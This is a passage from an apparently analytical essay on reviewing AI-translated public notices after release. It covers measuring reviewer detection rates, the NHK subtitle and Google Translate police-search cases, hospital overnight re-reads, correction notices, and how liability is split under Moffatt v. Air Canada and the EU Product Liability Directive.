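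Automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine because it is usually right, was weaker in the German experiment. Zouhar and colleagues found that people changed as many of the AI's marks at the end of the job as at the beginning. They accepted 84% of its marks just before a segment in which it had missed planted nonsense, and 73% just after. Seeing the AI fail kept them alert, but a good translation system rarely fails visibly, so its reviewers have less reason to stay suspicious.

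One remedy is for the reviewer to write down her own interpretation before she sees the machine's answer. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, recommends this for people who oversee AI in software security. A translator could read "until Friday" in the English and write "unsafe now, safe from Friday" before looking at the Spanish. Doing this for every sentence would be slow, but it takes only a few seconds for each date, dose or negation. Ghanem presents the benefit as a hypothesis with indirect support, so a department that adopts the practice should test whether it helps.

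Paying by the word discourages this care. At two cents a word, a reviewer earns $6 for a 300-word page whether she spends six minutes on it or thirty, so her hourly rate is $60 or $12, and she earns nothing extra for finding an error. This probably has some effect over a year. Still, the experiments don't show that quick workers are careless. Sarti and colleagues found no clear link between a translator's speed and how much she improved the text, and the German annotators didn't edit less as they went on, as tired people might. But errors appeared every few sentences in both experiments, so neither shows how tiredness affects someone who rarely sees one.

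### What the delay itself changes

None of these experiments compared checking a text before publication with checking it afterwards, so we can only infer from how the work is done whether delay makes reviewers better or worse.

Checking a translated notice after it goes live has three advantages. The translator is under less time pressure, because nobody is waiting for her to sign off before the notice can go out. (She still shouldn't relax, because if the notice is wrong, people are already reading it.) She also has evidence that didn't exist before publication. If three people rang the town hall overnight to ask whether the water was safe to drink, she knows which sentence to check first. And she can read a month of notices together. A reviewer who approves notices one at a time might correct "until" in four of them without noticing the pattern, but reading all four together would show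 her that the AI system has a problem with the word.

However, it is easy to assume that a page works when it has been up for three weeks without a complaint. Correcting a sentence after release also means admitting that the public read something wrong, whereas before release it can simply be changed. Virginia's health department showed how an organisation can respond when it faces that admission. People also forget context. An official who wrote only "Friday" in the English notice on Monday knows then which Friday she means, but three weeks later she may have to guess.

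The advantage of seeing patterns seems the most certain of these, because it comes from having the texts side by side and requires no assumption about anyone's state of mind. Reluctance to reopen a page is plausible but hasn't been measured. A department could easily measure it by giving its reviewers pages with planted errors, randomly labelling half the pages as live and the other half as awaiting release, and comparing how many errors the reviewers correct in each group.

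Ghanem makes a related prediction that, when volumes are high, auditing a sample afterwards will catch a larger share of errors than asking people to approve every item, because mass approval turns into rubber-stamping. He says the prediction would be wrong if approvers kept up their catch rate as the volume rose. It is not yet a finding, and even if it is right, it applies only to actions that someone can reverse.

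### Measuring the reviewers

The most direct test of a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many she corrects. The errors must go only into the copy she checks, never onto the live page, where they would mislead readers. Someone else has to plant them, keep a list, and stop her corrections of them from reaching the website. She should know that such tests happen but not when. The test pages need replacing regularly because reviewers talk to each other.

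A handful of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she corrects 14 out of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If she corrects 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. Few departments can plant 100 errors per person in a month, so most will have to combine results over a year or settle for a figure for the whole team.

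Invented errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently planted errors that she misses. If she misses 45% of the AI's errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and her score on planted errors overstates how well she catches the AI's. The simplest protection is to plant errors that the AI system has made in the past, such as "a partir del viernes" for "until Friday".

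If two people check the same pages without seeing each other's marks, their results can be used to estimate how many bad pages they missed, without planting any. Suppose two reviewers separately read the 500 Somali pages. The first finds 28 bad pages, the second finds 20, and 14 pages are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 14 of the second's 20, so her detection rate is about 70%. The second caught 14 of the first's 28, a rate of about 50%. The estimated number of bad pages is 28 × 20 / 14 = 40. Together they found 34, so about six remain that both missed.

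Biologists count fish in a lake by the same method, and it has the same weakness. It assumes that a page one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other, but some errors are hard for everybody to spot. Those errors appear on neither list, so the method underestimates the number of bad pages and overestimates the share that each reviewer catches.

The correction rate is the number that managers see most often, and on its own it says almost nothing about the reviewers. Suppose that they read all 10,000 pages in a month and correct serious errors on 10 of them, a rate of 0.1%. A manager could take this to mean that 99.9% of the pages were fine. But if the true error rate is 0.5%, there were 50 bad pages:

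detection rate = 0.1% / 0.5% = 20%

The reviewers found one in five of the bad pages, and 40 bad pages are still live. A system with a true error rate of 0.1% and perfect reviewers would have produced the same report. The report could also be the same if the AI had improved that month and the reviewers had got worse. In the extreme case, Ghanem writes, an operator who never overrides a machine that is known to make errors "is not reviewing", regardless of the documented process.

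The calculation is right only if all 10 corrections fixed actual errors. If four of them replaced an acceptable word with one the reviewer preferred, the detection rate is 12%.

The department also needs an estimate of the true error rate that doesn't come from the routine check. It could have its best reviewers go over 2,000 random pages slowly, twice. If they find 10 bad pages, the estimated rate is 0.5%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.27% to 0.92%. The routine reviewers' detection rate would then be between 11% and 37%, a wide range but all of it far below the 70% in the department's plan.

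If the careful check concentrates on risky pages, the department has to correct for that when it estimates the overall error rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows the size of the effect in English translations of Pali texts. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of 3,000 sampled items, but the sample deliberately included the 500 riskiest, and the panel found major errors in 28% of those. After weighting each risk group by its share of the whole collection, the estimate fell to 2.9%. A department that used the unweighted figure would rate its reviewers less than half as good as they were.

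Software can't replace the careful check, at least not without being tested itself. For *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), native speakers reviewed a random 20% of the translations that an automated check had passed, and judged 26.9% of that sample invalid. They accepted 95.9% of the Nepali translations but only 46.6% of the Tamil ones, so an average across languages would have misled users of both.

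Time per page is the easiest measure to collect, since the record already includes start and finish times. The median is better than the mean, which one page left open over lunch can distort. Comparing a 300-word page with its source means reading about 600 words, which takes well over two minutes even at a brisk 250 words a minute without pausing. The unaided translators in the German experiment took 58 seconds for a segment of about 18 words, or some 16 minutes for a 300-word page, and they were only marking errors. If the department's log shows a median of 90 seconds, its reviewers can't be comparing whole pages with the source. Even a median of 16 minutes wouldn't prove that they made the comparison, only that they had time to.

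## Correcting, withdrawing and telling the people affected

When the town's translator finds "a partir del viernes" ("from Friday") on Tuesday morning, she can correct the phrase or take down the whole notice. The town can also try to reach the people who read it overnight, and someone can work out why the AI system confuses "until" with "from" and stop it from happening again.

In ISO's terms, changing the phrase is a correction and removing the cause is a corrective action. Taking the notice down arguably counts as a correction too, since it eliminates the error, but it also removes the opening hours for free bottled water. ISO 17100 is less helpful for reaching readers. Under the standard, the agency delivers the corrected text to the client again, but the town's readers aren't the agency's clients, and nobody sends them the notice again.

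Readers can easily miss a correction if no one tells them about it. A family that read the notice on Monday and reopens it on Wednesday to check the water hours may miss that two words in the first sentence have changed.

### NHK's live subtitles

NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, streams an English-language television channel 24 hours a day. In April 2020 it began offering subtitles in other languages on the stream. AI Incident Database's *NHK ends AI-based multilingual subtitle service* (2025) reports that NHK made English subtitles from the audio and Google's software translated them in real time. NHK added Ukrainian on 2 March 2022, according to ABU's *NHK WORLD-JAPAN introduces Ukrainian subtitles* (2022). The service then had ten versions in nine languages: Chinese (in two scripts), French, Indonesian, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai, Ukrainian and Vietnamese.

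On Monday 10 February 2025, NHK's four o'clock news covered China's reaction to a summit between Japan and the United States. The report mentioned the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The Chinese subtitles used China's name for them, in phrases such as "Diaoyu Islands in Okinawa Prefecture". A member of staff noticed, and NHK ended the subtitle service in all nine languages the same day. By the time it announced this on Wednesday, it had begun reviewing the previous week and had confirmed similar errors over four days, according to AI Incident Database's *NHK to end multilingual subtitle service* (2025).

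Many Chinese readers would have seen nothing wrong with the subtitles, because "Diaoyu" is the ordinary Chinese name. Using it was an error only by NHK's own standards, so a reviewer fluent in Chinese who didn't know those standards might have let it through.

NHK had recent reasons to take the name seriously. In August 2024 a newsreader on its Chinese-language radio news departed from the script and said that the islands belonged to China. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications found that the broadcast conflicted with the Broadcasting Act and issued a warning, which it recorded in *NHK's Problems Related to International Radio Broadcasting, etc* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) reported that the director for international services resigned and that four other executives, including the president, gave up half a month's salary.

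The subtitle case is an extreme example of delayed review. Each subtitle disappeared within seconds, so every viewer who saw an error saw it uncorrected, and there was no page left to repair. NHK could only stop the system from producing more, which it did within hours. The discovery seems to have been luck, since the press reports describe an employee noticing the name, not a scheduled check, and the earlier errors had passed without anyone stopping the service. Looking back over one week also reveals little about the nearly five years before it.

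NHK had displayed a message throughout saying that the translation was automatic and "may not be complete", whereas readers of Meta's translations may not have known that they were reading machine translation. But like the warnings for patients that the HHS Office for Civil Rights recommends, NHK's message couldn't show which words were wrong. NHK still took responsibility for the errors. Its president, Nobuo Inaba, said that the translations had proved unstable and that this was "not an appropriate service for NHK", according to AI Incident Database's *Senkaku Islands Referred to as Diaoyu Islands in Subtitles of NHK Report* (2025).

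Ending the subtitles in all nine languages over a name in one of them was probably proportionate on Monday afternoon. Nobody at NHK could know which other names the software was getting wrong, or in which languages, and there is no time to check live subtitles. After the incident the previous August, another error about the same islands could have been damaging.

Ending the service for good is harder to justify. The reported errors were all in Chinese, and NHK could have suspended the two Chinese versions while it tested the others. It might also have corrected the name with a glossary, although that wouldn't prevent errors with other disputed names. Viewers who relied on the Ukrainian or Vietnamese subtitles were left with English. If the channel had carried a tsunami warning the following week, some of them would have been worse off with English than with an imperfect translation. NHK may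 have had evidence of wider problems, but the published accounts don't include any.

Inaba also said that NHK must urgently develop its own translation system. That could become a corrective action, since NHK would control which names the system used and when the system changed. NHK would still have to test the new system on disputed names, because the usual Chinese name for the islands will be just as common in the text a Japanese company trains on.

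The press reports of the 2025 announcement don't mention any message to the Chinese-speaking viewers. In the radio case, however, NHK apologised in Chinese on its shortwave and satellite radio news from 8:30 p.m., after the newsreader's bulletin had ended at 1:15 that afternoon, according to the minutes of a Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications working group, *公共放送ワーキンググループ（第24回）議事要旨* (2024). It repeated the apology on its domestic channel at 1:01 the next afternoon, exactly a day after the original bulletin, and posted an apology on its Chinese news site. NHK had no list of its listeners, but people who tune in at one o'clock often do so every day. A broadcaster or website that can't identify its audience can still put the correction where the same people are likely to come back.

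### Two searches by the roadside

At about three in the morning on 21 September 2017, a Kansas state trooper stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora for driving a car with a suspended registration. The trooper spoke no Spanish and Cruz-Zamora spoke very little English, so the trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop and showed him the Spanish translations. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas in *United States of America v. Omar Cruz-Zamora*, the trooper typed "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car" (he wasn't sure which), and Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". The trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

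Afterwards, one professional interpreter transcribed and translated the audio from the patrol car's camera, and another reviewed the recording. Google Translate had turned "Can I search the car" into "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which uses the verb for looking for something you have lost. Translated back, it came out as "Can I find the car?" Just before Cruz-Zamora said yes, he said something about the front of the car and looking for it, and then "¿Cómo?", which can mean "What do you mean?" The second interpreter counted nine times that he said he didn't understand.

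The interpreters had a camera recording of what Cruz-Zamora said, but nobody had kept what the trooper typed or what the software displayed. Translating the sentence again later was a reasonable substitute, but the second interpreter pointed out that Google adjusts its translations in response to users, so the result may have changed since the stop. The government had to prove that the consent was clear, so the gap in the record counted against it. In June 2018 the judge suppressed the evidence, so prosecutors couldn't use the drugs at trial.

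The government had argued that the trooper relied on Google in good faith, and that someone who speaks no Spanish can't tell whether a human interpreter is accurate either. That second point is true, and it applies to almost everyone who uses machine translation. The judge answered that the trooper had more reliable options. He thought it might be reasonable to use the software to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. A Texas court had accepted nearly the same Spanish phrase a year earlier, but in that case the officer had first asked in English while pointing at the trunk, and the driver had opened it. Both courts considered what the driver had understood, and the quality of the translation was only part of the evidence.

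The second search took place in Pennsylvania on 12 December 2018. A state trooper and Vismani Canales Carmenates passed a mobile phone back and forth to speak into Google Translate. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026) reports that the software left some long answers untranslated and turned part of another into "a bear for the girl the suitcase with the coat over coat". The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but didn't use them. A court suppressed the evidence, and the full Pennsylvania Superior Court upheld that decision on 14 December 2021. According to a summary by the defence firm Goldstein Mehta LLC, the judges also gave weight to the fact that the trooper asked to "see" instead of using a precise word such as "search".

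In both cases the later examination changed the legal effect of the search, but the troopers had already gone through the cars. Cruz-Zamora had been under indictment for more than seven months when the judge ruled, and Carmenates waited three years for the appeal. The examination could still have an effect because the trial depended on the consent and hadn't yet happened. Excluding the evidence also works a little like a corrective action, since the exclusionary rule exists to deter police misconduct at later stops.

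A later check doesn't always change the outcome. In a case that began with a police stop in February 2020, a federal judge in Pennsylvania again found consent through Google Translate invalid. But he let prosecutors use the fentanyl the officer found, Slator's *Google Translate for Police Translation Communication* reports. According to *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent*, the search was still valid because police can search a vehicle without a warrant when they have good reason to suspect a crime.

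Organisations outside the courts often have a similar power to undo the effects of an error. If a benefits office's AI-translated letter gives the wrong deadline, the office can accept late applications from people who have already read it. The health department has no similar way to undo the effects of a wrong dose. So before publishing, it is worth asking which consequences of a mistake the organisation could reverse.

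### Scans that a specialist reads again in the morning

Hospitals have long used delayed review at night, and they have measured it better than anyone has in translation. For example, a patient with a headache has a brain scan at two in the morning. A radiologist in training reads it, and the hospital treats the patient or sends them home based on that reading. In the morning a fully qualified radiologist reads the same scan, and someone phones the patient if the second reading differs in a way that matters. With X-rays, the emergency doctor sometimes does the first reading.

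| Study | First reader | Scans | Differences counted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues, Nottingham | Trainee radiologists | 993 | 144 (14.5%) of any kind | 56 (5.6%) could have changed treatment |
| Tranovich and colleagues, West Virginia | Emergency doctors | 16,111 | 1,044 (6.5%) of any kind | About 230 needed a phone call; 20 return visits |
| Son and colleagues, Seoul | Trainee radiologists | 171,419 | 759 (0.4%) that led to a recall | Of 686 followed up, 147 admitted and 41 with adverse outcomes |
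| Friedman and colleagues, Toronto | Trainee radiologists | 18,185 | 28 (0.15%) that emergency doctors logged as significant | 16 with a major effect on care |

The rates range from 14.5% to 0.15% mostly because the studies counted different things. Dean, Qadi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call*, included every change a consultant made, even to findings that wouldn't have affected urgent treatment. Friedman, Merman and Chopra (2013), in *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, relied on busy emergency doctors to write down the cases that worried them, and probably missed some. A manager comparing error rates between two translation departments could easily be misled in the same way if one counts every edit and the other only complaints.

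Serious harm was rare. Dean and colleagues went through the notes of the Nottingham patients two years later and found no documented harm, even among the 18 whose first reading had a major error. They partly credit the morning review, but say their data can't establish this. *Patient recalls associated with resident-to-attending radiology report discrepancies* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2022), a study in Seoul, found no deaths in hospital within 30 days. The 41 adverse outcomes were 40 delayed operations and one admission to intensive care. But none of the studies shows how many errors the second reader missed, because each treats the second reading as correct.

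Recalled patients in Seoul needed admission more often when the second reading took longer. Among those whose final report came more than nine hours after the first, 24.4% were admitted, compared with 17.2% of the others. The association held after the researchers allowed for the type of scan and disease. Delay might still not be the cause, since sicker patients may come in when no senior radiologist is there. The researchers found no such link between delay and adverse outcomes.

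In Toronto the corrected reading arrived after 8.6 hours on average, and 19 of the 28 patients had already left the emergency department. The doctors reached all 28 by phone. Friedman and colleagues recommend telling patients who go home at night that they may get a call within 24 to 36 hours, and checking their phone number before they leave. This is a better warning than NHK's because it tells people what will happen and by when. A clinic could print a similar warning on an AI-translated sheet: "A translator will check this tomorrow. If anything is wrong, we will phone you on this number."

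In Seoul, only about 60% to 80% of patients recalled by phone returned to the emergency department, depending on the disease. Some refused and went to an outpatient clinic instead.

*Radiograph Interpretation Discrepancies in a Community Hospital Emergency Department* (Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty, 2019) describes the four-grade scale that the West Virginia hospital used to decide whom to call. Grade 1 needs no action. Grade 2 needs a phone call, for example to order an antibiotic from the pharmacy. Grade 3 brings the patient back for treatment such as splinting a fracture, and grade 4 means a risk of serious harm. The doctor on the morning shift assigns the grade instead of the doctor who misread the X-ray, and nurses make the calls. Only 2% of the differences in interpretation were grade 3 or 4.

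The scale would suit translations too. A clumsy phrase in a discharge sheet would be grade 1, a wrong appointment time grade 2, and a wrong dose that the child may already have taken grade 3 or 4. Unlike the usual labels of minor, major and critical, the scale sorts errors by what someone must now do for the reader.

Recall works in these hospitals because every scan belongs to a patient whose name and number the hospital has. The second reading has a fixed time and a particular doctor responsible for it, and someone on shift is assigned to phone patients. A public web page has none of this by default. The town doesn't know who read its notice on Monday night, and unless it has set a time for the check, it can't tell readers when to look again. But plenty of AI translations go to known people. A hospital that gives a family a translated discharge sheet has their phone number, and so does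 a town that sends its warning as a text message. In those cases, there is little excuse for correcting the translation without telling the people who received it.

### How much reaching people can add

The earlier exposure model counted only readers who arrive after the correction. For the water notice, corrected after twelve hours, a quarter of the readings are still to come, and reviewers who find 70% of serious errors can protect at most 17.5% of all readings. Now suppose that the town also sends a corrected text message. It reaches 40% of the people who read the wrong version, and half of those haven't yet drunk the water. If each reading is a different person, the message adds

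0.7 × 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10.5%

and brings the total to 28%. If the correction comes after 24 hours, it protects only 4.4% of the readings by itself. Even if only a quarter of the people reached are still in time by then, the message adds 6.6%, which is more than the correction does. The percentages for reach are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The later the review, the more of its remaining value lies in contacting people who have already read the text.

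### What has to exist before the error

Most of these responses depend on records and permissions that nobody can create afterwards. The first is a version history that automatically saves the texts the translator would otherwise have to save by hand at the start of her check, including those already replaced. The Kansas interpreters had to guess what a screen had shown because nobody had saved it. With a history, a translator who finds "a partir del" in one notice can also search the town's other notices for it, much as NHK looked back over its week. After someone changes the glossary or the model, the town can run all the old notices containing "until" through the system again to check whether the error has gone, instead of assuming that the correction worked.

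The second is a list of where each text went. For letters and text messages, this means names and numbers. For a web page, it means the other sites, social media accounts and community groups that received a copy. But people who fear the immigration authorities may avoid a service that asks for their number, so the town could make its alerts voluntary and ask a Spanish-language radio station and the local churches to pass on corrections to everyone else.

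A human translator should prepare a template for the correction notice in advance, in every language the town publishes in. The notice should go at the top of the page, in the language of the error, and should both admit the error and give the right instruction. In English, it might read: "Corrected Tuesday, 9:40 a.m. The tap water is NOT safe now. Do not drink it until Friday. An earlier version of this notice had the dates wrong." "This page has been updated" would also be accurate, but a reader who drank the water on Monday wouldn't learn from it that she should watch for symptoms.

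Finally, somebody on duty must have the authority to switch off the AI system, not only to take down a page. The switch should work separately for each language and type of text, so that an error in Chinese names doesn't leave Ukrainian viewers without subtitles. The town also has to decide in advance what readers will get while the system is off, such as the English text with a phone number for an interpreter.

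It should also settle how to restart the system, or a temporary stop may become permanent because nobody wants to approve the restart. One possible rule is to translate old notices privately until reviewers have checked 300 in a row without finding a serious error. If the true rate of serious errors were 1% or higher, reviewers who miss nothing would find none in 300 notices at most about 5% of the time. If reviewers find only half of the serious errors, the town needs about 600 notices for the same assurance.

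## Allocating responsibility and liability

Suppose the town has hired a translation agency to check its live notices within 24 hours. The Spanish water notice goes up at half past nine on Monday evening, and its first sentence mistakenly says "a partir del viernes" ("from Friday"). The agency gives the job to a freelance reviewer, who opens the page at half past nine on Tuesday evening, misses the error and marks the notice as correct. Three readers are ill by noon on Wednesday, when a resident who reads both languages rings the town hall and the town corrects the page.

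| Reader | Read the notice | Drank the water | What a good check on Tuesday evening could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Monday, 10 p.m. | Monday, 10 p.m. | Nothing |
| Marta | Monday, 10 p.m. | Wednesday, 7 a.m. | Helped only if the town had then sent her a message |
| Luis | Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Wednesday, 8 a.m. | Shown him the right date |

They could try to claim against the town, the company that supplied the AI system, the agency or the reviewer. The legal basis differs for each claim, and so does how much it matters what time the reader saw the notice.

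### The town that published the notice

The town is the obvious target for a claim, because the notice is on its website. The best-known ruling on an organisation's responsibility for an automated statement concerns Air Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied in time, but the airline refused his claim.

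Rivers (2024) decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, as a case of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares, plus interest and fees.

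He found that the correct page didn't protect the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. The town's website also has the correct English notice, but a reader who needs the Spanish version can't check it against the English. In February 2023, 89 days after Moffatt bought the first ticket, an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update might have helped later customers, but the airline still owed Moffatt the full loss.

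The ruling has limited authority. In an email to colleagues titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal academic Steve Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, though he expected many similar cases. A separate legal commentary, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms it did not produce.

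The town has better arguments than the airline had. Rivers based the duty of care on the relationship between a business and its customer, but Ana bought nothing from the town. In the United States, state laws also restrict when people can sue a local government. The town could argue that it wasn't careless, since a quick translation that is usually right protects more people than no translation. That argument is much easier to make if, before anything went wrong, the town wrote down why it chose to publish first and review later.

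The town could also dispute that the error caused any harm. Damages for misrepresentation put the claimant where she would have been without the false statement. If the town had published nothing in Spanish on Monday, Ana would probably have drunk the water anyway. Her lawyer would reply that the town had a duty to warn residents about the bacteria, so the right comparison is with a correct notice. The answer depends on whether the law where she lives recognises such a duty.

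Luis has a stronger case. By Wednesday the town had had a day and a half to correct the notice, and its own policy set a 24-hour deadline. He would say he read the notice after the check should have made it safe to rely on. A public promise of delayed review could help him further, because it would give him a reason to trust an old notice more than a new one.

By statute, a publisher in American health care must also have a qualified translator review certain machine translations. Youdelman and de Kervor write that anyone who breaks this rule may face an investigation by the civil rights office or, in some circumstances, a civil suit. To show that failing to provide language help leads to claims, they cite a study that found 35 malpractice and negligence cases.

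### The company that supplied the AI system

If the town pays compensation, it may want to recover the money from its supplier, but its contract may not allow it to recover much. Suppliers of online software commonly promise nothing about the accuracy of its output and cap their liability at about a year's fees. If the town pays $2,400 a year for the system and has to pay the three readers $60,000, such a cap would let it recover at most 4% of the compensation.

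Ana, Marta and Luis never agreed to those terms. In the European Union they could rely on product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was careful. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) explicitly extends this liability to software. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original cut-off was 9 December, but products launched that day would have been covered by neither this directive nor the 1985 one it replaces, so a correction in May 2026 changed the date.

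Suppose the same events happen in an EU town in 2027, with a system launched that year. It doesn't matter whether the software runs on the town's computers or over the internet. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and loss of personal data files. All three readers are ill, so they could claim. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as that of a tenant who missed a benefits deadline because of a mistranslated letter. It doesn't cover damage to reputation either, such as that of the Indian politician who was declared dead in output from Meta's software. Other national laws may still help these people.

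It is less clear whether a mistranslation is a product defect at all. The preamble excludes information, including the content of media files and e-books. The European Court of Justice had made a similar distinction in 2021 in *Krone* (C-65/20), under the 1985 directive. An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip recommending grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on for about three hours and suffered a painful skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the wrong advice had nothing to do with the newspaper's characteristics as an object.

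The AI company would argue that Luis, like the newspaper reader, was harmed by believing a sentence. Luis would reply that a newspaper can be well made and still contain bad advice, whereas translation software that turns "until" into "from" has failed at its only purpose. The preamble gives him some support, because it lists the live traffic data in a navigation system among the digital services that count as part of a product, so the directive doesn't exclude information merely because it is information.

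Luis's argument seems stronger if he typed the English notice into a translation app himself. The software's output on the town's website has become an ordinary published text, and a court might treat it much like the newspaper column. Until a court decides such a case, the town shouldn't assume its supplier will have to pay.

If the software counts, Luis still has to show that it was defective, meaning it lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. People may not be entitled to expect perfect translations, but they can probably expect more from a system sold for emergency alerts. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as the smoke alarm mentioned in the preamble, failed to do so. A notice that "this translation may contain errors" wouldn't be enough, because under the preamble a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

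The company would lose some familiar defences. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If the company replaced the translation model last week and the new model confuses "until" with "from", it is responsible for that model too. It also loses this defence if it fails to supply an update needed to keep the product safe, though the preamble discusses this mainly for cybersecurity and adds that the directive creates no duty to supply updates.

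A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time. It is not enough that the company itself didn't know. This would be a weak defence here, since anyone who reads English and Spanish can see the mistake.

The company also can't reduce what it owes Luis by pointing out that the agency's reviewer missed the error, because under Article 13 another party's act or omission does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. A contract with the town can't limit Luis's claim either. National law may let the company claim part of the money from the agency afterwards.

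This makes the town's review records valuable to both sides. If Luis presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include earlier reports from customers about "until". If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product lacks a log that EU or national law required.

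Telling readers about an error can start the time limit for suing. A person harmed by the error has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. A company therefore doesn't make claims expire sooner by keeping quiet. In most cases, they then expire only ten years after the product's release.

The town itself might become a manufacturer if it has a translation tool built and offers it to residents under its own name. Substantially modifying someone else's product and putting it into use can have the same effect. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Januschewsky, a communications specialist who builds his own software, takes the view that a business that only uses AI internally doesn't become a manufacturer. He gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT and is still liable for errors in them under the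 existing rules.

### Which countries are ready

The directive has to become national law by 9 December 2026, and many countries are behind. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that by about August, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain, had shown no public progress.

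Germany has since caught up by passing a new product liability law. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), reported that the law had passed. According to Januschewsky, it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. Nicolas (2026) wrote in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that it would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament.

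In a country that misses the deadline, someone suing a private company generally has to rely on the old national law, though judges must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the old rules, so Luis's chances could depend on which country he lives in. The old rules also still cover systems launched before 9 December 2026. A later update can bring such a system under the new rules if it amounts to a substantial modification, for instance by changing the product's performance in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment and making it more dangerous.

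National laws will also differ where the directive permits it. Finland, for example, will still deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make it easier for claimants to obtain a presumption of defect in technically complex cases. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this wording.

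### The agency and its contract

Under ISO 17100, a translation service provider that gives work to a third party keeps "full responsibility" for ensuring that the third party meets the standard. If a freelancer with no relevant experience makes a mistake, an agency can't keep its claim to conformity by blaming the freelancer's inexperience, since checking that experience was the agency's job. Barros found that the United Nations language services put contractors' work through the same controls as in-house work.

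The clause concerns conformity with the standard, so it doesn't settle who pays Luis, and ISO can't award him damages. The standard also excludes post-edited machine translation, so it may not apply to checking AI notices at all. If the town wants the agency to answer for its freelancers in this work, the contract should include that explicitly.

The contract also needs a deadline for complaints that allows for delayed review. Suppose the town must report faults within 14 days of receiving the agency's work. It learns of the error in the water notice the next day, so it can complain in time. But if the reviewer also misses a wrong dose on a vaccination page, and a second reviewer finds it ten weeks later, the town's right to complain will have expired eight weeks earlier, before most of the page's readers had seen it. A better clause would count the 14 days from when the town discovers the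 error, with a final limit of perhaps two years so that the agency isn't liable indefinitely.

A cap on liability raises a similar problem. If the agency charges $6 to check a page and limits its liability to that fee, the town can recover at most $6 when the agency misses a wrong dose. The agency can fairly reply that nobody can take on unlimited risk for $6. The parties could set one cap for routine pages and a much higher one for notices about health or safety. The agency would charge more for those notices and insure itself against the added risk.

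Professional indemnity insurance commonly covers claims made during the policy year, and many policies require the insured person to promptly report anything likely to lead to a claim. Delayed review is meant to find errors after release, and some of them will need to be reported. If an agency misses a serious error in March, corrects it in June without telling its insurer, and hears from a lawyer in November, the insurer could refuse to pay because the error wasn't reported in June. A policy for "translation services" may also leave it unclear whether checking an AI system's live output is covered, so the agency should get an answer in writing. Reed Smith advises companies facing the new EU rules to review their product liability, cyber and technology policies for exclusions and for contractual duties to indemnify others.

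### What the reviewer takes on

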